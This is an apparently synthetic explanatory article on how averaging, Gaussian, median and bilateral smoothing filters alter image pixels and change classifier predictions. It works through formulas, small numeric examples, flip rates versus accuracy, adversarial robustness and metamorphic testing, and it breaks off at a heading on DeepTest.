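# Blur filters and image classifiers: how averaging, Gaussian, median and bilateral smoothing change predictions

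## Smoothing filters, image classifiers and changed predictions

A smoothing filter, or blur filter, replaces each pixel in a digital image with a value computed from the pixels around it, so that neighbouring pixels differ less. An image classifier is a program that gives an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Blurring an image before classifying it sometimes changes the label, even when a person would see the same object in both versions. How often this happens depends on the filter and its strength, the size of the image and the classifier.

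*Smoothing Images*, Huamán's tutorial for the image-processing library OpenCV, covers the four most commonly used filters. An averaging filter replaces each pixel with the plain mean of its neighbourhood. A Gaussian filter also takes a mean, but gives nearby pixels more weight. A median filter takes the neighbourhood's middle value. A bilateral filter works like the Gaussian, but also gives less weight to pixels whose brightness differs greatly from the centre pixel's, which preserves edges to some extent.

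### Images as grids of numbers

A computer usually represents a colour image as three grids of whole numbers from 0 to 255, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A colour photograph 800 pixels wide and 600 high holds 1.44 million numbers. A grey image needs only one channel.

Smoothing is a neighbourhood operation, which means it computes each pixel of a new image from a small window of pixels around the same position in the original. For the averaging and Gaussian filters, a grid of weights called the kernel sets how much each pixel in the window counts, and the kernel size is the width of that grid in pixels. If a pixel has the value 200 and its eight neighbours all have the value 40, a 3×3 averaging filter changes it to (200 + 8 × 40) / 9, or about 58, and the bright spot nearly disappears. The filter does the same to a speck of sensor noise as to a real detail, such as the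 glint in an animal's eye.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier computes one score for each class and returns the class with the highest score, the top label. In the simplest kind, the linear classifier, each score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Farhadi and Pratt (2026), in *Lecture 2*, of a university course on deep learning, work through a grey image of four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is

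0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

"Dog" scores much higher than "ship". The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, with a constant of 3.2. The weights for "ship" are 0, 0.25, 0.2 and −0.3, with a constant of −1.2.

This toy example is small enough to blur by hand. The table adds a second, invented image with one bright pixel and shows how both images change when a filter replaces all four pixels with their mean.

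| Pixel values | Cat | Dog | Ship | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56, 231, 24, 2 | −96.8 | 437.9 | 60.8 | dog |
| the same, averaged (78.25 each) | 142.0 | 386.6 | 10.5 | dog |
| 0, 0, 0, 200 | 401.1 | 3.2 | −61.2 | cat |
| the same, averaged (50 each) | 91.1 | 248.2 | 6.3 | dog |

Filtering changes the classifier's top label for the second image but not for the first. Such a change is a *flip*, whether or not the original label was correct.

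The *margin* measures how far a prediction is from changing. It is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is 437.9 − 60.8, about 377, for the first image and 401.1 − 3.2, about 398, for the second. To measure a filter's effect, one recomputes the margin for the original class after filtering. If it is negative, another class now scores higher and the predicted label has changed. Filtering reduces the margin to about 245 for the first image and to −157 for the second.

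The image with the larger margin was the one that flipped. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, proved that a flip can occur only if the margin is no larger than the absolute change in the predicted class's score plus the largest absolute change in any other class's score. Averaging changed the first image's dog score by 51 and its cat score by 239. The sum, 290, is less than its margin of 377, so no flip was possible. For the second image, the two changes add up to 555, which is more than its margin of 398. A flip was therefore possible but not guaranteed, since the changes could also have pushed the scores further apart.

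Most classifiers in practical use are neural networks, which stack many layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step between them. During training, software runs the network on labelled images and adjusts the weights to raise the score of the right class. A final softmax step often converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and people read the largest as the network's confidence. Nobody can work out by hand how a blur will change the scores, because the network has millions of weights and many nonlinear steps. The usual way to find out is to run the network on both the original and the blurred image.

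The two dominant designs for image classifiers are the convolutional network and the vision transformer. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image, much as a Gaussian filter does, but it learns the weights in training and applies many grids in each layer. Each layer combines only neighbouring values, so it takes several layers to combine information from distant parts of the image. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. A 224×224-pixel image gives 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. Every layer, including the first, can combine information from all the patches. This design builds in fewer assumptions about images, so it needs more training data. When trained on about 1.3 million images without strong regularisation,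 the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, but they matched or outperformed them when trained on 14 million to 300 million images.

### Three datasets and the size of a blur

Most of the experiments on blur use one of three collections of labelled images.

MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, all greyscale and 28×28 pixels (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, including frogs, ships and trucks. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

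ImageNet is far larger, with 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million photographs in its usual version. It became the standard test of object recognition through an annual contest that began in 2010, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The photographs vary in size and average 472×405 pixels, according to *Understanding the impact of image and input resolution on deep digital pathology* (2022). Most networks need a fixed input size, so the standard procedure for testing, given in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), is to scale each image until its shorter side is 256 pixels and then cut out the central 224×224.

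These image sizes matter a great deal for blur because kernels are measured in pixels, and each pixel covers a larger share of a smaller image. A 5-pixel kernel spans 16% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, enough to merge a frog's eye with its head. On a 224-pixel image it spans 2%, and a person may hardly notice the change. A kernel would have to be 35 pixels wide to cover the same share of the larger image. Benchmark designers allow for this by using weaker blur on smaller images. In the machine-learning library YAMLE, which includes a copy of the code for a well-known ImageNet blur test, the three mildest settings for out-of-focus blur have radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on 64-pixel images, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on images of 32 pixels or fewer.

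The effect of a blur also depends on whether it is applied before or after resizing. Shrinking an average ImageNet photograph to the standard size multiplies its dimensions by about 0.63, so a 5-pixel blur before the shrinking acts like a 3-pixel blur after it. Small images are enlarged instead, which widens any blur already applied. Kalita and Singh applied a very mild Gaussian blur, with a 3×3 kernel and a standard deviation of half a pixel, to four datasets at their original sizes. They then enlarged the images to 224 pixels for four convolutional networks whose main weights came from ImageNet. The third column of the table is derived from the enlargement, and the last two are their measurements.

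| Dataset | Original width | Kernel width after enlargement | Mean pixel distance | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCTMNIST (retinal scans) | 28 | 24 | 6.1 | 14.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 21 | 5.5 | 9.1% |
| STL-10 (objects) | 96 | 7 | 5.3 | 2.2% |
| Intel-Scene (landscapes) | 150 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 2.5% |

Predictions changed far more often on the two datasets of tiny images. Image size is probably a large part of the reason, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect because the datasets also differ in subject, number of classes and how well the networks classify them.

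The pixel distance is the straight-line distance between the original and blurred images at the network's input, with each image treated as one long list of numbers between 0 and 1. It is a poor guide to flips. The blur moved the landscapes furthest but changed few of their labels. On CIFAR-10, making the images 10% brighter moved them more than three times as far as the blur did (19.1 against 5.5) but flipped only 2.8% of the labels. Flips depend on how far the network's scores move, and a small loss of fine detail can move them a lot even when a large uniform change barely does.

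### Flip rate and accuracy

Flip rate and accuracy loss are different quantities, so a flip rate of 9% does not necessarily mean that accuracy fell by nine points. An invented example of 100 images shows the difference.

| Label on the original | Label after the filter | Images | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 78 | no |
| right | wrong | 8 | yes |
| wrong | right | 5 | yes |
| wrong | a different wrong label | 3 | yes |
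| wrong | the same wrong label | 6 | no |

The classifier got 86 images right before the filter and 83 after it, so accuracy fell by three points. But 16 labels changed: eight from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and three from one wrong label to another. The fall in accuracy is the number of right answers lost minus the number gained, 8 − 5, while the flip rate counts all 16 changes. The flip rate can never be smaller than the change in accuracy, and it can be much larger.

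In real systems, many predictions can change even when accuracy barely does. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested models that locate buttons and other elements on a computer screen. This task differs from classification, but changed predictions can be counted in the same way. Changing the visual style of the screens switched 698 of 4,680 predictions, about one in seven, between right and wrong. Of these, 378 became wrong and 320 became right, and the net change in accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that style made no difference.

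A stable label can also be wrong. On the retinal scans, Kalita and Singh's four networks were right only 62 to 65% of the time, yet they kept their label in 91 to 93% of trials with six mild alterations, including blur. (One of the six, a slight rotation, left these small images unchanged, which slightly inflates the second figure.) Many of the wrong labels never changed. Across all four datasets, a score based on this stability was worse at identifying mistakes than the network's own confidence on the unaltered image.

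### Why anyone smooths an input

People blur a classifier's input for four quite different reasons, and the reason decides which number is worth reading.

Some studies blur images to imitate camera faults. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) simulate an out-of-focus lens, a camera in rapid motion and a camera moving quickly towards its subject, among other defects. Because the blur represents conditions the classifier will encounter in use, the natural measure is accuracy on the degraded images, averaged over types and severities of corruption.

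Software testers compare a classifier's predictions on an image before and after blurring. If the blur is mild enough that a person would still give the same label, the classifier should too, so a changed prediction exposes a fault even when the test image has no label. Someone still has to check that the blur is mild enough. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure the stability of predicted labels under small changes separately from accuracy, using sequences of more than 30 slightly altered frames. For most kinds of change, they count how often the label differs from one frame to the next.

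Smoothing is traditionally used to remove noise, as in Huamán's tutorial, and here it is meant to help the classifier. LeCun and colleagues' table of MNIST results includes an old example, a classifier that labels each digit by finding the most similar digits in the training set. In Kenneth Wilder's experiments, its error rate was 3.09% on the raw images and 1.80% after he had straightened the digits, removed noise and blurred them. The table does not separate the three steps, so the blur's contribution is unknown. Judging a filter used this way requires measuring both the accuracy gained on noisy images and the accuracy lost on clean ones.

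The remaining reason is attack and defence. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier err. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered in this way. It found that a change too slight to see could alter a network's prediction, and that images made to fool one network often fooled others with a different design or different training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) calls such changes "intentionally worst-case", which distinguishes them from noise or camera faults. An adversarial perturbation needs far less change per pixel than random noise because its changes all push the classifier's scores towards a wrong class, while random noise pushes them in no particular direction. The relevant measure is therefore the classifier's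 performance under the worst change within a set limit, which can be terrible even when its average performance over typical changes is fine.

An attacker can use blur to cause an error, and a defender can smooth every input to try to weaken the attacker's pattern. A defender can also treat a label that changes under smoothing as a sign of an attack. Kalita and Singh attacked images by changing each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 255, then checked how steady the labels were under their six alterations. Ranking images by steadiness placed a clean image above an attacked one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking them by the network's confidence did so only 37% of the time, because the attack had raised the network's confidence in its wrong answers. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, though far fewer of the attacks then succeeded.

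The same filter can make a correct prediction wrong or restore one that image damage had changed. In the four-pixel example, averaging turned the pixels 0, 0, 0, 200 into four pixels of 50 and changed the label from "cat" to "dog". If the picture was of a cat, the filter made a correct prediction wrong. If it was of a dog, with all four pixels originally at 50, and a faulty sensor had put all the light into one corner, the filter restored the correct label. The calculation is the same in both cases, which differ only in whether the contrast that the filter removed came from the object or from the sensor fault.

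## What the four filters do to the same pixels

The four filters differ in how they combine the brightness values in a pixel's window. A 3×3 window is small enough to check by hand. In the formulas below, f(x, y) is the original brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, and g(x, y) is its brightness after filtering.

### Averaging and Gaussian filters

For a window of k × k pixels, the formula for averaging is

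g(x, y) = (1/k²) × Σ f(x + i, y + j)

The sum runs over every horizontal offset i and vertical offset j in the window. In a 3×3 window, both offsets run from −1 to 1, and each of the nine pixels has a weight of 1/9. OpenCV's reference page *Image Filtering* lists this as the normalized box filter. The window width is usually odd, so that one pixel lies in the middle. An even width shifts the picture. Tsybina, Tyukin and colleagues (2026), in *The Neuromorphic Supremacy*, filtered handwritten digits with a 6×6 average whose offsets ran from −3 to 2, which moves every stroke half a pixel both horizontally and vertically.

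The Gaussian filter's weights follow a bell curve:

h(i, j) = A × exp(−(i² + j²) / (2σ²))

g(x, y) = Σ h(i, j) × f(x + i, y + j)

Sigma (σ) is the standard deviation of the bell curve in pixels, and it sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. The constant A makes the weights add up to one. The curve never reaches zero, so software cuts it off at the edge of the kernel. The exponential splits into a horizontal factor and a vertical one, so software can blur the rows and then the columns. For a 31×31 kernel, that takes 62 multiplications per pixel instead of 961.

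A programmer can choose the kernel size and sigma separately. Given only the size, OpenCV derives sigma from it:

σ = 0.3 × ((k − 1)/2 − 1) + 0.8

This gives a sigma of 0.8 for a 3-pixel kernel, 1.1 for 5 pixels, 1.7 for 9 and 5.0 for 31. According to a reply in the OpenCV forum thread *Sigma computation in getGaussianKernel*, the rule fits about three standard deviations into the kernel, with some adjustment for rounding. That is right for large kernels such as the 31-pixel one, where the outermost weights lie exactly three standard deviations from the centre. At 3 pixels they lie only 1.25 standard deviations away, so the kernel cuts off a good part of the curve.

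The strength of a Gaussian blur depends on sigma as well as kernel size. Kalita and Singh's mild blur used a 3×3 kernel with a sigma of 0.5, which puts 62% of the weight on the centre pixel. OpenCV's default sigma for the same kernel size puts 27% there. As sigma grows, all nine weights approach 1/9, the weights of an averaging filter.

The examples below use a common rounded version of the 3×3 Gaussian, with weights in the ratio 1-2-1 in each direction. The centre pixel has a weight of 4/16, the pixels directly above, below and beside it have 2/16 each, and the corners have 1/16 each. These weights correspond to a sigma of about 0.85.

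Averaging and Gaussian filters are both convolutions. They replace each pixel with a weighted sum of that pixel and its neighbors, using the same fixed weights across the whole image. Filtering the sum of two images therefore gives the same result as filtering each image and adding the results.

### Median and bilateral filters

The median filter sorts the values in the window and keeps the middle one:

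g(x, y) = median of all f(x + i, y + j) in the window

The median filter sorts the values in a window around each pixel and replaces the pixel with the middle value, which is the fifth of nine in a 3×3 window. The output is always a value that some pixel in the window already had, and the other eight values affect it only through their order. The filter is not a convolution, because the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians. For example, the three-pixel windows 0, 0, 9 and 0, 9, 0 both have a median of 0, but adding them pixel by pixel gives 0, 9, 9, whose median is 9.

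The bilateral filter takes a weighted mean, but it works out new weights for every pixel. Tomasi and Manduchi (1998), in *Bilateral Filtering for Gray and Color Images*, gave the filter its name, though similar filters had appeared a few years earlier. With Gaussian weights, their formula is

g(p) = (1/W) × Σ f(q) × exp(−d² / (2σs²)) × exp(−(f(q) − f(p))² / (2σr²))

Here p is the centre pixel, q runs over all the pixels in the window, and d is the distance in pixels between them. The calculation has four steps:

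1. Give each pixel a spatial weight, which falls with its distance from the centre. The spatial sigma, σs, sets how fast.
2. Give each pixel a range weight, which falls with the difference between its brightness and the centre pixel's. The range sigma, σr, sets how fast.
3. Multiply the two weights, and multiply each pixel's brightness by the product.
4. Add up the results and divide by W, the sum of all the weight products.

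A pixel has a range weight of 0.61 if its brightness differs from the centre pixel's by one range sigma, 0.14 at two range sigmas and 0.01 at three. Because the weights depend on the image, the bilateral filter is not a convolution either. Brightening the whole image by a fixed amount does not change the weights, but doubling its contrast does unless the user also doubles the range sigma.

### A speck, an edge and a set of stripes

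The table gives the centre pixel's new value after each filter is applied to three small patterns. The speck is a pixel of 190 surrounded by pixels of 100. The edge is a window with two columns of 50 and one of 200, so the centre pixel is 50. The stripes are vertical lines one pixel wide that alternate between 0 and 255.

| 3×3 filter | Speck (190) | Edge (50) | Bright stripe (255) | Dark stripe (0) |
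|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 110 | 100 | 85 | 170 |
| Gaussian, 1-2-1 | 122.5 | 87.5 | 127.5 | 127.5 |
| Median | 100 | 50 | 0 | 255 |
| Bilateral, range sigma 75 | 118.4 | 59.5 | 253.4 | 1.6 |
| Bilateral, range sigma 25 | 188.9 | 50 | 255 | 0 |

The bilateral rows use equal spatial weights, so the filter differs from plain averaging only in its range weights. Equal spatial weights are close to real practice with small windows. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) placed 3×3 bilateral filters in front of a classifier with a spatial sigma of 10, which gives even a corner pixel a spatial weight of 0.99.

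Averaging reduces the speck more than the Gaussian does, because it gives the centre pixel a weight of 1/9 instead of 1/4. The median removes it completely, since the middle value in the sorted list is 100 and 190 comes last. For the bilateral filter, each neighbour differs from the centre by 90, so at a range sigma of 75 it has a weight of exp(−90² / (2 × 75²)), or 0.487. The eight neighbours together weigh 3.89 and the centre weighs 1, so the new value is (190 + 3.89 × 100) / 4.89, about 118. At a range sigma of 25, each neighbour's weight drops to 0.0015, and the speck keeps nearly all its brightness.

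At the edge, the pixel across the boundary changes as well as the centre pixel, so the next table shows four pixels spanning the boundary.

| 3×3 filter | Pixels across the edge | Largest step between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 50, 200, 200 | 150 |
| Averaging | 50, 100, 150, 200 | 50 |
| Gaussian, 1-2-1 | 50, 87.5, 162.5, 200 | 75 |
| Median | 50, 50, 200, 200 | 150 |
| Bilateral, range sigma 75 | 50, 59.5, 190.5, 200 | 131 |
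| Bilateral, range sigma 25 | 50, 50, 200, 200 | 150 |

Averaging turns a single jump into a ramp of three equal steps. The median leaves a straight edge unchanged, because at least six of the nine pixels in every window lie on the same side as the centre.

The median preserves corners and thin lines less well. At the corner of a bright square, only four of the nine pixels in the window are bright, so the corner pixel turns dark. A bright line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine, so it vanishes. A bilateral filter with a small range sigma keeps such a line because it averages the line's pixels mainly with one another. Tomasi and Manduchi show this on a photograph of a kitten, whose whiskers stay crisp although they are much thinner than the filter's window.

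### Why averaging reverses fine stripes

The filters' results differ most on the stripes. Averaging swaps bright and dark and keeps a third of the contrast. The Gaussian filter turns the stripes uniform grey. The median filter swaps bright and dark at full contrast, and the bilateral filter leaves the stripes almost unchanged.

The averaging and Gaussian filters are both convolutions with symmetric kernels. Any image is a sum of wave patterns that differ in fineness, direction and position. These filters multiply the height of each wave by a number without changing its spacing or position. The *frequency response* gives that number for every fineness.

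Take a wave cos(wx) that runs across the image, where w is the angle it advances per pixel. The rows above and below are identical, so a 3×3 average comes down to the mean of a pixel and its left and right neighbours:

[cos(w(x − 1)) + cos(wx) + cos(w(x + 1))] / 3 = cos(wx) × (1 + 2 cos w) / 3

The 1-2-1 weights similarly give cos(wx) × (1 + cos w) / 2. The table lists both factors by wavelength in pixels.

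| Wave repeats every | Averaging, (1 + 2 cos w)/3 | Gaussian 1-2-1, (1 + cos w)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 8 pixels | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 pixels | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 pixels | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 pixels | −0.33 | 0 |

One-pixel stripes alternate between 0 and 255, with a mean of 127.5. Averaging multiplies each pixel's difference from that mean by −1/3, so bright stripes fall to 85 and dark stripes rise to 170. It inverts every wave that repeats in fewer than three pixels. The Gaussian filter removes one-pixel stripes completely and doesn't invert any wave. A classifier that relies on fine texture may therefore receive inverted texture after averaging and no texture after Gaussian smoothing, which could lead it to predict different labels.

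For patterns that vary in both directions, the horizontal and vertical factors multiply. Averaging therefore reduces the contrast of a single-pixel checkerboard to (−1/3) × (−1/3), or 1/9, of its original value, but leaves the bright and dark squares in place. The median filter leaves the checkerboard unchanged, because five of the nine pixels in each window match the centre.

The median filter has no frequency response, because its effect on a wave depends on the rest of the image. On a flat background, it swaps stripes of 0 and 10, just as it swaps stripes of 0 and 255. Adding the same faint stripes to a background that brightens by 20 per pixel gives columns of 0, 30, 40, 70, 80 and 110. Each column's brightness lies between those of its two neighbours, so the median leaves the stripes unchanged. Averaging would multiply the stripes by −1/3 on both backgrounds.

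The bilateral filter has no frequency response either, and its effect on stripes depends on their contrast. With a range sigma of 25, stripes of 0 and 255 pass unchanged. For stripes of 0 and 10, the range weight across the boundary is 0.92, so the filter acts almost like plain averaging. These stripes come out as 6.5 and 3.5, reversed and with 30% of their original contrast.

### Blurring more than once

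Applying two Gaussian blurs in a row multiplies their frequency responses. An untruncated Gaussian with standard deviation σ has the response exp(−σ²w²/2) at angular frequency w. Multiplying two of these responses adds their exponents, so blurs with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ are equivalent to a single blur with variance σ₁² + σ₂². For example, a blur with a standard deviation of 3 followed by one with a standard deviation of 4 has the same effect as a single blur with a standard deviation of 5.

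*Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* (Lindeberg, 2023) lists this rule with two others. In a one-dimensional signal, further Gaussian blurring never increases the number of peaks and dips. In an image, it never makes a local peak brighter or a local dip darker. The Gaussian is the only smoothing kernel that has these properties and meets some regularity conditions. Averaging does not guarantee these properties, and in the striped image it turned every dip into a peak.

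The rule holds exactly for continuous images. On a pixel grid, the usual method samples the bell curve at whole pixels. Lindeberg finds that this approximates the continuous blur very well once sigma exceeds about 0.75 to 1, but poorly at very fine scales. A sigma of 0.5 should give a variance of 0.25, for example, but the sampled weights have a variance of 0.215. Cutting the kernel short can lower the variance even more. OpenCV's formula for a 3-pixel kernel gives a sigma of 0.8, or a variance of 0.64, but the three weights have a variance of only 0.48. The variances of the actual weights always add exactly, so their sum gives the combined strength of several small blurs. The 1-2-1 weights have a variance of 0.5, and applying them twice gives the weights 1-4-6-4-1, with a variance of 1.

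Repetition affects the other filters differently. A second 3×3 average returns the reversed stripes to their original order, at 1/9 of their original contrast. A second median restores the original image at full contrast. Repeated bilateral filtering flattens the areas between edges. Tomasi and Manduchi applied it five times to a colour photograph and got a cartoon-like picture with most of the shading gone and the edges still sharp.

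### How much noise remains

Camera noise makes each pixel a little too bright or too dark. The standard model adds an independent random number from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to every pixel. In a flat part of the image, a convolution multiplies the variance of this noise by the sum of its squared weights. That sum is 9 × (1/9)², or 1/9, for 3×3 averaging and (3/8)², or about 0.14, for the 1-2-1 Gaussian. The median has no fixed weights, but the variance of the median of nine such random numbers is known.

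| 3×3 filter | Share of noise variance remaining | Noise of standard deviation 20 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.11 | 6.7 |
| Gaussian, 1-2-1 | 0.14 | 7.5 |
| Median | about 0.17 | 8.2 |

Of the four filters, averaging removes the most noise. The share of noise variance that remains after bilateral filtering depends on the range sigma. With equal spatial weights in a 3×3 window, this share approaches 0.11 when the range sigma is much larger than the noise, and 1 when the range sigma is much smaller.

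Smoothing also turns the fine grain of the remaining noise into faint blotches a few pixels across, because it correlates the noise in nearby pixels. Before filtering, the correlation was zero. The windows of two adjacent pixels share six of their nine pixels, so averaging raises the correlation between them to 6/9, or 0.67. The 1-2-1 Gaussian gives the same figure. At a distance of two pixels, the correlation is 0.33 after averaging and 0.17 after the Gaussian.

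Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels completely white or black and leaves the rest unchanged, reverses the ranking. A white pixel of 255 on a background of 100 raises each of the nine 3×3 averages that include it by 17, so averaging replaces one bad pixel with a square of nine slightly bad ones. If 10% of pixels are faulty, 61% of 3×3 windows contain at least one.

The median does not depend on how extreme the outlying values are. In a flat grey area, its output is wrong only when at least five of the nine pixels in the window are white, or at least five are black. With 5% of pixels white and 5% black, that happens in about one window in 15,000, so the filter reduces around 5,000 faulty pixels in a 224×224 image to three or four. Even with 40% of the pixels faulty, only about 4% of the median's outputs are wrong. The bilateral filter removes this noise poorly, because a faulty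 pixel differs so much from its neighbours that its own value keeps most of the weight in the average. With a range sigma of 25, a white pixel on a background of 100 stays at 255. With a range sigma of 75, it falls only to 180.

Noise also weakens the median's advantage at edges. In *Does median filtering truly preserve edges better than linear filtering?*, Arias-Castro and Donoho (2009) proved that, contrary to the usual claim, the median does not in general remove noise from images with edges better than linear filters such as averaging. They modelled an image as smooth regions with sharp boundaries, added noise of a fixed strength to each pixel and chose the best window size for each filter. As the image gains pixels, the worst-case mean squared error of both filters falls in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the image's width in pixels. Making the image eight times as wide therefore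 cuts the error to about a quarter.

In the edge example, the window on the dark side holds six pixels of 50 and three of 200. Averaging gives 100 without noise and 100 on average with it. The median gives 50 without noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20, the dark and bright values still do not mix, so the median is the second-highest of the six dark values, about 63 on average. If the noise were as large as the jump between dark and bright, the values would mix thoroughly and the median would average just under 100, almost the same as the mean.

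Arias-Castro and Donoho's theorem concerns rates of improvement in ever larger images, so it does not rule out a useful advantage at a particular size. The median keeps the main edges sharper in a well-lit photograph, where the noise is far weaker than those edges, but it may not in a dark, grainy one. Arias-Castro and Donoho's remedy is to apply a median over a small window to reduce the noise, then a median over a larger one. The error then falls in proportion to n^(−6/7), so making the image eight times as wide cuts it to about a sixth.

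### The choice of range sigma

The bilateral results above differ greatly between range sigmas of 25 and 75. The next table shows the speck and edge examples at more settings, again with equal spatial weights.

| Range sigma | Speck (190 among 100s) | Edge (50 beside 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190.0 | 50.0 |
| 25 | 188.9 | 50.0 |
| 50 | 134.8 | 50.8 |
| 75 | 118.4 | 59.5 |
| 150 | 111.7 | 84.9 |
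| no limit (plain averaging) | 110.0 | 100.0 |

The best range sigma here is around 50. The speck differs from its surroundings by 90, and the edge is a jump of 150. At a range sigma of 50, a difference of 90 has a range weight of 0.20 and a difference of 150 has a weight of 0.01, so the filter removes more than half of the speck and barely changes the edge. If the speck had also differed by 150, no range sigma could have separated it from the edge, because the range weight depends only on the size of the difference. In Tomasi and Manduchi's demonstration, the noise is much smaller than the edge. They filter a step of 100 grey levels under noise with a standard deviation of 10, using a range sigma of 50, which is five times the noise and half the step.

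The table is consistent with OpenCV's guidance that sigma values below 10 have little effect and values above 150 have a very strong one. For simplicity, OpenCV suggests setting both sigmas to the same value. The demonstration program in Huamán's tutorial instead sets the range sigma to twice the window width and the spatial sigma to half the width. A 3-pixel window therefore gets a range sigma of 6, which is too small to do much, while a 31-pixel window gets 62. As the program steps through larger windows, the blur grows partly because of the window and partly because of the range sigma.

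The effect of a given range sigma also depends on how the software stores brightness. Stalder and colleagues used range sigmas of 0.1 and 0.05 on images with values from 0 to 1, which correspond to 25.5 and 12.75 on the 0-to-255 scale. Tsybina and colleagues give a range sigma of 50 for digit images they had converted to pure black and white. If black was 0 and white was 1 when the filter ran, every range weight was at least 0.9998, and the bilateral filter acted almost exactly like a Gaussian filter. If white was 255, the weight between black and white pixels was about two in a million, and the filter changed almost nothing. The first case is more likely, since they coded the pixels as 0 and 1.

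A bilateral filter with a larger spatial sigma can preserve detail that a smaller one removes. Tomasi and Manduchi filtered a photograph with a range sigma of 100 and found that detail lost at a spatial sigma of 3 reappeared at 10. When the spatial weight is very broad, the filter compares each pixel with a large part of the image, and position hardly matters. Pixels of equal brightness then all get nearly the same new value, so the filter adjusts the picture's tones, making it hazy but leaving its details in place.

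### Brightness, histogram, colour and borders

The weights of the averaging and Gaussian kernels add up to one, so these filters preserve the image's mean brightness, apart from rounding and border effects. In the speck example, averaging spreads the extra 90 units of brightness over nine pixels, 10 each, while the median removes them. A median filter can therefore considerably lower the mean of an image with thin bright lines on a dark background. The bilateral filter can also change the mean, because its weights vary from pixel to pixel.

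Ignoring borders, averaging and Gaussian filters cannot raise the variance of pixel values across the image, because their frequency responses never exceed 1 in magnitude. They usually lower it. The median filter can leave the variance unchanged, as it does for the stripes.

A histogram counts how many pixels have each brightness. Averaging and Gaussian filters add values that the original lacked, so a black-and-white drawing gains greys along every edge. The median adds no new values, so the drawing stays black and white. The bilateral filter narrows each peak in the histogram. In Tomasi and Manduchi's noisy step, the dark and bright pixels form two separate peaks, and the filter narrows both without filling the gap between them.

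Most filters treat the red, green and blue channels of a colour image separately. A median filter can then produce a colour that no pixel had. In a window with three pure red pixels, three pure green and three pure blue, each channel contains three values of 255 and six of 0, so all three medians are 0 and the result is black. Averaging the same window gives dark grey. In Tomasi and Manduchi's example of a red jacket against a blue sky, ordinary smoothing widens a faint pink-purple line into a broad band. Their own filter, applied to each channel separately, made the line more pronounced but no wider. They therefore measure the overall colour difference on a scale designed to match the differences people see, and use it to compute one range weight for all three channels. The band then shrank, and no new colours appeared.

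At the border of the image, part of the filter window falls outside it. According to OpenCV, software can fill in the missing pixels by repeating the outermost ones or using zeros, among other options, and OpenCV's median filter always repeats the outermost pixels. Using zeros darkens the border. In an image where every pixel is 90, a 3×3 average with zeros outside gives 60 along the sides and 40 in the corners. The outermost ring makes up 12% of the pixels in a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image but less than 2% in a 224×224 image, so border handling matters most on small images, where blur is already strongest.

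## The four filters as software tests: DeepTest and VeriVis

Programmers usually test software on inputs whose correct outputs they already know. For an image classifier, that means labelling every test image by hand. Metamorphic testing needs no labels, because the tester changes an input in a way that should affect the output predictably, runs the program on both versions and checks whether the two outputs relate as expected. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the method in a 1998 technical report, which went online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020).

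*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates metamorphic testing with a program that computes sines. For any x, sin(x + 2π) must equal sin(x), and sin(−x) must equal −sin(x). A program that breaks either rule has a bug, which the tester can find without knowing the correct value of any sine.

For a classifier and a smoothing filter, the rule is that the label stays the same:

label(filtered image) = label(original image)

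If the blur is mild, every change in the predicted label then counts as a failure. The rule detects only inconsistency, so a classifier that labelled every picture "truck" would pass.

Two tools from 2017 applied this idea with smoothing filters. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest for networks that steer cars. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) presented VeriVis in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* and ran it mainly on image classifiers. Kexin Pei and Suman Jana worked on both tools.

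| Filter | DeepTest settings | VeriVis settings |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | kernel sizes 3, 4, 5, 6 | every kernel size from 2 to 10 |
| Gaussian | kernel sizes 3, 5, 7 | not tested |
| Median | window sizes 3, 5 | window sizes 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| Bilateral | window 9, both sigmas 75 | not tested |

VeriVis skipped the even median sizes because OpenCV's median filter accepts only odd ones.

### DeepTest: all four filters on three steering networks

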